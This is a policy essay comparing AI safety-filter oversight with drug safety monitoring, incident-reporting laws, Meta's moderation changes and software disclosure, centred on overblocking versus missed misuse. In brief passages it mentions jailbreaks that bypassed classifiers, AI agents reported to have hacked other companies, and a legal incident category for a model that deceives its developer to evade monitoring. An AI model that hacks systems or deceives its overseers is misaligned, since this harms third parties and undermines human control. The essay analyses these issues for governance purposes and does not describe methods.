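Warnings have had mixed results. In June 1998, the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about the change. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of patients on the drug who had an illness or took another medicine that made it unsafe for them fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third. The drug left the general US market in 2000.

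Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could damage the liver, so the FDA repeatedly told doctors to test patients' blood. Doctors were much more likely to test patients once before treatment than to keep testing them every month. David Graham and colleagues found in 2001 that the share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to about 45% after four rounds of warnings, but fewer than 5% had received every recommended test by their third month of treatment.

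In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications. Some warnings changed behavior quickly and strongly, but many had a delayed effect or none. Repeated warnings tended to have larger effects, and they reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones. Warnings about one group of patients often affected other groups too, as happened with antidepressants. About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the review provides less evidence about ordinary warnings than the total of 49 suggests.

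A new filter takes effect for everyone at once, but the AI lab still needs to tell people who have adapted to the old one. Teachers who gave up on Fable 5 in June won't find out on their own that it can answer their questions in August. Unlike a drug manufacturer, the lab has a record of which accounts the old filter blocked, so it can message those users.

### When people stop reading the warnings

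When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may also show an alert about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts tend to dismiss the useful ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers considered about half of the overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, which suggests that most of the overridden allergy alerts were unnecessary, but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone which alerts to remove and which to make more prominent.

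Making an alert harder to dismiss can also cause harm. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. With the block, doctors abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

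Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction alerts. One hospital varied the form of the alert by the severity of the danger, and the other showed every alert in the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, partly because the first hospital's software did not let doctors continue with those combinations. But doctors at the first hospital also accepted more of the moderate alerts, 29% compared with 10%, although doctors at both hospitals could override them.

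Although AI users can't override a block, they can stop noticing notices that they've been switched to a weaker model, and then trust its answers as if they came from the stronger one. A small label naming the model on every answer is less disruptive than repeated pop-ups, and it's still there when someone checks the work later. The lab can interrupt users only when they have to do something, such as choose whether to continue with a weaker model. It can also count how many people open the explanation or change their request after each kind of notice, and drop the notices that nobody uses.

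### A model change notice

A good change notice needs a short version for the people affected and a full version for anyone who wants to check it. The short version can be one sentence, such as "You can now ask about blood test results." The full version should give both error rates and explain how the lab measured them.

The lab's notice should describe wrongly blocked requests in detail but give missed misuse only as an overall rate. An attacker learns little from a miss rate of 3%, because a few dozen attempts would reveal much the same thing. But miss rates by topic would show where the filter is weakest.

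The notice below is an illustration. The lab, the model and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Biology filter 1.3 for Model A |
|---|---|
| Date | March 2, 2027. Replaces version 1.2. |
| Where it applies | The lab's own apps and developer service from March 2. Partner clouds keep version 1.2 until March 16. |
| What changes | Model A now answers questions about blood tests, symptoms and school biology. |
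| What stays the same | Requests to alter viruses or design toxins still go to Model B. Each answer names the model that wrote it. |
| Reason | Version 1.2 blocked too many harmless questions. Users sent 1,900 reports about it in January. |
| Harmless questions wrongly blocked | Version 1.2: 240 of 4,000 (6.0%). Version 1.3: 60 of 4,000 (1.5%). Reviewers applied the new rules to the same stored questions for both versions. |
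| Harmful requests missed in tests | Version 1.2: 10 of 500 (2.0%). Version 1.3: 14 of 500 (2.8%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 4.6%). The rise could be chance. The tests included attacks that the lab had kept out of training. |
| Misuse missed in real use | Unknown. In a two-week silent trial, reviewers read 10,000 biology requests that version 1.3 would have allowed and found none harmful. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. |
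| Why the lab accepts the risk | Wrong blocks fall by three quarters. Account monitoring continues, and the lab found no evidence that the newly allowed answers help with weapons work. |
| When the lab will reverse the change | If reviewers confirm that version 1.3 allows a serious attack that version 1.2 stopped. |
| If the filter blocks you by mistake | Select "Check again" for an immediate second check. If that fails, select "Report" for a reply within three working days. |
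| Next review | June 1, 2027. The head of biology safeguards is responsible. |
| Earlier versions | The lab keeps every previous notice online and marks corrections with a date. |

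## Who outside the lab can check or require a change?

When an AI lab publishes a change notice, it has usually measured its own error rates and judged for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A drug company, by contrast, has to satisfy a regulator that can overrule it. The European Union has begun to use similar powers over AI models, and three US states have passed laws that require labs to report the worst incidents. None of these laws requires a lab to report how much harmless work its filters block.

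### What drug regulators can order

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to a drug's label. The FDA first notifies the manufacturer, which has 30 days to propose new wording or argue that the label needs no change. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides normally have up to 30 more days to talk, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. A manufacturer that disobeys faces fines and can't legally keep selling the drug.

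The same law lets the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on the market when reports and health records aren't enough to assess a serious risk. The studies can be slow. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had not started about a fifth of them.

US drug-labeling rules also treat tightening and loosening differently. The maker of a brand-name drug can usually strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the FDA, which reviews the new text afterwards, but it needs approval before weakening one. A company can therefore act on an urgent risk without waiting, but it can't quietly drop a warning that hurts sales.

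In Europe, the medicines safety committee PRAC can recommend changes but can't order them. When it recommends a label change, it sets a deadline for the company to apply for the change, and the company has to respond. After a formal review of a medicine authorised across the EU, the European Commission can make the outcome legally binding. The Commission can also fine companies up to 5% of their EU turnover for breaking their obligations.

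### What AI laws require labs to report

The three state laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They don't cover a model trained with fewer, however capable it is. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In effect from | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
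| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, as in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
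| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. All three states require a lab to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

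The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of reportable incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
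- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same list. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone has used it to cause harm doesn't fit any of its four categories. These laws therefore probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the Amazon findings or the 11 months when its biological weapons classifiers weren't running on contractors' chats.

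The states also keep incident reports confidential. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Outside researchers can search individual reports in the FDA's database for patterns, but they won't be able to do this with the states' reports.

#### When a framework has to change

Large developers must publish a safety framework, a document that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, all three states give it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. (In Illinois, the framework duty starts in 2028.)

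A lab doesn't have to announce every change to a safeguard. If it promises in its framework only that "classifiers block help with biological weapons", it can raise a threshold without rewriting that sentence. But if it promises that the classifiers catch at least 95% of harmful test requests, loosening them so that they catch 90% breaks the promise. The lab must then fix the classifiers or publish a new framework, and it risks a penalty for not following the old one.

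A lab can therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework. New York asks for a description "in detail", which may make this harder. A New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks.

The states also require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides which changes count as substantial. A new classifier that runs outside the model probably wouldn't count.

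All three laws contain an exception that bears on the argument over the Amazon report. They exclude from catastrophic risk information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's defence that other AI models could find the same flaws would not be enough under this wording. The rule makes it harder for labs to excuse weak safeguards by pointing to each other's models, but it may also count as catastrophic risk some help that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

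#### The European code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives them one way to comply. When the code came out in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories must send a first report within two days if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and it must explain any safeguard that failed or was bypassed.

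The code covers weakened safeguards more directly than the state laws do. Each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. The code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version of that model. If a lab deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its explanation, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Signatories must also review their whole framework if they have reason to believe safeguards have become materially less effective. Any update needs a dated changelog with reasons.

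| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The lab weakens a safeguard | No incident report; a new framework within 30 days if the framework materially changes | A new risk assessment before release, if the change materially undermines the case for the model's safety |
| Someone finds a bypass, but no harm follows | No report | Possibly a "near miss", which can require an updated Model Report within a reasonable time |
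| A bypass leads to serious harm | A report if the harm is catastrophic | A first report within 2 to 15 days |
| The filter blocks harmless work | No duty | No duty, only a statement of principle |

The statement of principle encourages labs to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It acknowledges that precise safeguards take more effort than blunt ones. But signatories don't have to measure how many harmless questions they block, and each lab is the first to judge whether a change is "material".

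#### What the AI Office can do

Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before demanding measures against a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" at EU level. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, lists access to models for evaluation among the AI Office's other powers. The Commission says the office prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues".

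The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

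The investigation concerns the agents' actions, not the labs' filter settings, so it may reveal little about how the office would judge a revised classifier. The office may also lack the staff to examine many revisions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

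### Testers, evaluators and auditors

In the United States, most outside checks on safeguards still depend on the labs' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't order a lab to change anything.

CAISI's tests have nevertheless led to changes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested successive versions of its classifiers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

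CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July 2026 revision. Because the same testers examined both versions, they could judge whether the change made the filter harder to break. But Anthropic is the public's only source for the favourable result, and such tests don't measure overblocking.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them, and he wants legislation to require them, along with testing and auditing. An embedded evaluator could read the draft rules for a filter, check how reviewers labelled the test questions, and see results the lab chose not to publish. But access alone doesn't give the evaluator the power to stop a change.

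In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

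Illinois will require annual audits of large developers starting in 2028, under a law that Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates to July 6, 2026. An auditor with no financial interest in the lab must check whether it has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The lab can't make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the lab chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. An auditor could also find that a lab fully followed its framework even if its filter wrongly blocks half of all biology questions.

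### Would outside review make filters too strict?

Labs profit from loosening their safeguards, which is the argument for outside review. Anthropic may have had good reasons to narrow Fable 5's biology filter in August, for example, but only an outsider with access to the unpublished rate of missed misuse could confirm that.

The argument against letting officials approve or require filter changes is that they may prefer a filter that is too strict. The public would see their mistake if an attack followed their approval of a looser filter, but might never hear about vaccine research delayed by a strict one.

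Drug regulators have described this pressure themselves. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA, said in 1974 that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalled that his team was ready to approve a new form of insulin in 1982 after only four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

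These accounts show that some officials felt the pressure, but they don't measure how much harm it did. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years. The earlier pace was therefore probably too slow, though a shortage of reviewers could explain that just as well as fear of blame could.

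Other research suggests that regulators can be too lenient as well as too cautious. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that this was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and that about 24% to 28% would be better. For prostate cancer it was too lenient, and 1.2% to 1.5% would be better.

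Regulators can also be slow to tighten restrictions, as the FDA was with rofecoxib. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate in 2004 that the officials who had approved a drug also decided what to do about its later safety problems, so acting on those problems meant admitting a mistake. A government tester that has publicly praised a filter might also find it hard to admit later that the filter has problems.

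Most of this evidence concerns drug approvals, so it is an imperfect guide to changes in a filter. Still, AI officials will probably face more pressure to tighten filters than to loosen them, because under current laws they receive reports of serious harm but not of overblocking. So far, state laws limit the damage this pressure can do because they don't give officials a general power to set a filter's threshold. In June, the federal government used export controls instead.

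Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease they treated had wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. People whose questions an AI filter blocks have no comparable groups, and many of them don't know one another.

#### Giving officials both sides

The simplest remedy is to make labs tell whoever reviews the change both how often a filter misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. If filter A misses 10 of 500 harmful test requests and filter B misses 8, an official who sees only those numbers will choose B. But if A blocks 2% of harmless biology questions and B blocks 16%, B would wrongly block 140,000 more of every million such questions. The difference between 10 misses and 8 could easily be chance, so A is probably the better filter unless a miss would be catastrophic.

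The reviewer should choose, or at least check, the test questions, since a lab could lower either rate by picking easy ones. The reviewer should also keep some of the harmful requests secret from the lab.

Drug regulators have also changed how they make decisions. FDA reviewers now use a standard form that sets a drug's benefits and the available alternatives beside its risks. PRAC includes members who represent patients and healthcare professionals. A panel reviewing a biology filter could similarly include a working virologist and a teacher as well as weapons experts.

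Officials who order a lab to tighten a filter should have to meet the same standard as a lab that wants to loosen one. They could publish an estimate of how many harmless requests the order will block, then compare it with the lab's actual figures on a fixed date. If the order blocks ten times as many as they expected, they would have to justify it again or withdraw it.

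## Where does the comparison with medicines fail, and what can fill the gap?

The case for borrowing from drug safety is that tests before release miss problems in both medicines and safeguards, so AI labs should learn from reports of real use, as drug regulators do.

The method works for medicines because of four conditions, which hold much better for overblocking than for missed misuse:

| Condition | Side effects of medicines | Overblocking | Missed misuse |
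|---|---|---|---|
| Harm produces reports | Often | Often | Rarely, and perhaps never before a catastrophe |
| The product stays the same while evidence accumulates | For years | For weeks or months | For weeks or months |
| The danger doesn't react to countermeasures | True | Mostly true | False |
| The people harmed are mostly the users | True | Mostly true | Mostly false |

### Harm that nobody reports

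A teacher who runs into a filter can complain, much as a patient can report a rash. A fraud victim seldom knows whether the criminal used a chatbot, so labs have to search for misuse themselves. This approach can still work for common crimes, because a lab can sample conversations and compare rates.

For the worst harms, the lack of reports makes it hard to adjust safeguards in time. European regulators restricted the fibroid drug Esmya after four serious liver injuries, but if a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the first reported case could already be a catastrophe.

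Drug regulators can sometimes predict a rare harm from a milder one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients in a trial develop jaundice together with signs of damaged liver cells, and nothing but the drug explains it. A rule of thumb called Hy's law predicts that the rate of liver failure will be roughly a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000. An AI lab could similarly count near misses and bypasses of its safeguards. But the one-in-ten ratio comes from earlier drugs that injured people, and nobody knows how many bypasses of biology safeguards would lead to one attack. Decisions about catastrophic misuse will have to depend mainly on tests of what a model can do, as they did when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

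### Short-lived versions and known denominators

Merck sold the same molecule, rofecoxib, for five years. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months and revised the filters between releases, so an error rate measured in June may describe a system that hardly anyone uses by December.

This changes the method more than it weakens it, because labs can easily repeat their tests. Doctors rarely restart a suspect drug, but a lab can send the same question to the old and new versions a hundred times each, with the filter on and off, and learn within hours which part caused a block. However, a lab can't wait three years for a pattern to emerge.

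Unlike drug regulators, labs also know the total amount of use, so they can calculate how often a problem occurs. This makes the method stronger for AI than for medicines, but only for people inside the lab.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for new methods when a safeguard blocks them, whereas a drug that damages the liver doesn't start causing harm in a different way because doctors test patients' blood. Suppose 100 people a month try to misuse a model, and its filter stops 95 of them. If a tenth of those it still stops find a way past it each month, the filter will stop only about 50 a month after six months, even though nobody has changed it.

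The drug method works considerably less well for AI filters. Each extra year of data makes the estimate of a drug's side effect more precise, but old data on a filter may come from attacks that people no longer use. A lab should therefore date its estimates of missed misuse and replace them with estimates based on new attacks, even if the filter hasn't changed.

Adaptive behavior also occurs with medicines, though in drug misuse rather than side effects. In 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced a pill that was harder to crush and inject. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin, because some of them had switched to heroin. Counting only OxyContin misuse would have made the new pill look like a success. Monitoring of drug misuse may be a better model for AI misuse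 than monitoring of side effects, because it has to track people who switch products.

A lab adjusting its safeguards also has to consider people other than the user. A patient can read a drug's label and decide that the benefit is worth the risk, but when a criminal uses a chatbot to steal someone's savings, the victim never had that choice. Warning the user doesn't protect the victim, so drug labels are a poor model for preventing misuse. The main exception is a user who is also the person at risk, such as someone in distress talking to ChatGPT. Monitoring can still work if labs also collect evidence from banks, police and hospitals.

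### From algorithmovigilance to general-purpose models

Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, proposed "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) describes it as evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Embí argued that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using it, so a beneficial tool can become harmful even if no one alters it.

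In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) describe how five practices from drug safety could apply to algorithms: studies after approval, case reports, a standard vocabulary, tests of causation, and documents that tell doctors and patients about known problems. To test causation, investigators would reproduce the error, then remove parts of the system one at a time to find the part responsible.

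Balendran and colleagues also listed differences between drugs and AI. AI systems are easier to update, their performance depends on more factors in their surroundings, and studying them can require access to private medical records. The list omits attackers, which is reasonable for software that reads hospital scans, but attackers are the hardest part of monitoring a public chatbot.

Work on algorithmovigilance does cover something close to overblocking. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists complaints and "unintended access or exclusion" as things to monitor. It recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment and including alert thresholds, named people and criteria for rolling back a change.

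Other proposals apply to AI more generally. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards judging the benefits and costs of regulation, and cites the US databases for drugs and vaccines as examples. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individuals' reports about deployed AI, which seems well suited to wrong blocks. The draft incident form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) records the model's version, its existing safeguards, and whether the people affected were users. This would help with short-lived versions and victims who weren't users, but only if somebody recognises the incident.

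Critics have objected to both the unit that drug-style monitoring tracks and the numbers it produces:

- *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that watching each model for a decline in performance suits narrow medical tools but not general-purpose ones. It proposes monitoring by capability instead. A lab could apply the idea by following, for example, how its filters handle questions about viruses across every model it offers, so that the record doesn't start again with each release.
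- *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. Its remedy is to estimate exposure and harm separately. Balendran and colleagues cite a database of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, and without the amount of use that total can't show whether AI is becoming safer.

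Reports are still worth collecting, but both criticisms mean that a public database would be much more useful if labs also published how many requests each version handled.

### What happened when Meta loosened its moderation

Social media companies have long dealt with both mistaken removals and people who change tactics to evade enforcement. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its enforcement by ending fact-checking in the United States and relaxing its rules on topics such as gender and sexual identity, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

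Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes to its filters. Automated searches would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. Meta also raised its classifiers' thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes, leaving them off until it could improve them.

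Meta had good reason to change its moderation, but the way it made the changes was less convincing. It estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day, 10% to 20% of the removals may have been mistakes. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's recognition that automated flagging had caused errors. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The board also asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries in crisis.

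#### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals?

Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the weekly number of mistakes had fallen by more than 75% by August.

A company can reduce its mistakes by removing less, and SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argued that the drop in mistakes came partly from looking for fewer violations. Meta's figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, help test this. *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community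 Standards Enforcement Report*.

The December 2024 estimate implies that precision was already between 80% and 90%. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If mistakes fell by 75%, to about 38, and precision rose to 90%, Meta would now remove about 380 posts, 342 of them correctly. It would make 112 fewer mistakes but also remove about 508 fewer posts correctly. The real numbers will differ, because the 75% covers only the United States and the later precision figures are global. Still, a modest improvement in precision can't explain such a large drop in mistakes, so Meta must also have removed much less.

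#### Did harmful content increase?

Meta measures harmful content by its prevalence, the estimated share of all views in which people saw something that broke the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, but not for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | Before the new policy |
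| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Last of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

In the missing second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed a further increase to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, and it then took steps to limit the damage. So the looser enforcement did let more violent content through, though how much more is hard to determine. Prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, but Meta changed how it labelled the samples during that period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would also help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports.

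Meta could have separated these effects by having reviewers label one set of posts under both the old and new procedures. It could also have kept a random group of users under the old thresholds for a while. Such experiments are feasible on a social network. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how people behaved.

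The argument over hate speech is harder to settle. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* reports that Facebook's removals of hate speech fell by 79% while its prevalence barely moved. The institute concludes that either Meta had been removing huge amounts of material that users would never have seen, or the prevalence measure misses much of what they do see. A third possible explanation is that Meta narrowed its rules at the same time, so some posts that used to count as hate speech no longer count towards either figure. An AI lab that rewrites its definition of harmful biology could make its own figures just as hard to interpret.

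#### Counts from outside

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that studied Grok's images, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that violent threats rose from about 1,800 in the six months before the change to 7,600 in the six months after. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000. In a separate study by the Anti-Defamation League, antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9, according to JNS. (The league called this a 500% increase, but the daily averages imply 360%.)

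Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both claims could be true, because a few thousand extra threats against politicians would barely change an average over billions of users.

The outside counts also have weaknesses. They compare the periods before and after a new president took office, and lawmakers may have received more comments of every kind after the change. The center classified the comments with language models that were about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Random labelling errors probably can't explain a fourfold rise, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's policy.

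#### Later problems

At the end of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled false positives. In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that automated systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to AI. In November, Meta employees complained that AI moderation often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta's precision figure doesn't settle the matter, because it measures removed content, and a wrongful ban can take away someone's entire account.

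Meta's record is still more informative than anything AI labs regularly publish, because it covers both kinds of error over time. Labs could copy the precision measure almost immediately, but prevalence would be harder to measure. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 views contains about 20 violations, but the most serious AI misuse is probably too rare to appear in a sample that size. Outsiders can also collect public Facebook comments, while chatbot conversations are private.

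Meta also hasn't found a good way to measure its success against organised opponents. Its estimate of mistakes for December 2024 left out its actions against large-scale spam attacks. In 2025 it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres and found that the operations were growing more sophisticated, but that count doesn't show how many scammers remained.

### What software security can add

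Software companies use a procedure called coordinated disclosure, which is designed for intelligent opponents and can begin before anyone is harmed. A researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps the details secret until the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days a common deadline and set a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

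Software vulnerability disclosure, with its 90-day deadline, suits a reported jailbreak better than drug monitoring does. One reproducible bypass is enough to justify an investigation, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring it. A lab that runs its own model can also update it for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install a patch, so 90 days would often be too long. Anthropic had a new classifier in place less than three weeks after the government acted on Amazon's report.

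But a software patch usually corrects a specific error without changing the rest of the program. A new filter rule may stop only some versions of an attack, and it can also block harmless work, as Anthropic's July classifier did. A lab could meet every disclosure deadline by making its filters steadily stricter, and the procedure would not measure the resulting overblocking.

To prevent this, a lab could keep a jailbreak report open until it has tested variations of the attack and rerun a fixed set of harmless requests. It could also handle wrong blocks the way it handles jailbreaks. If a filter blocks a textbook question about natural selection, anyone can reproduce the fault, so the report can have a number, an owner and a deadline too.
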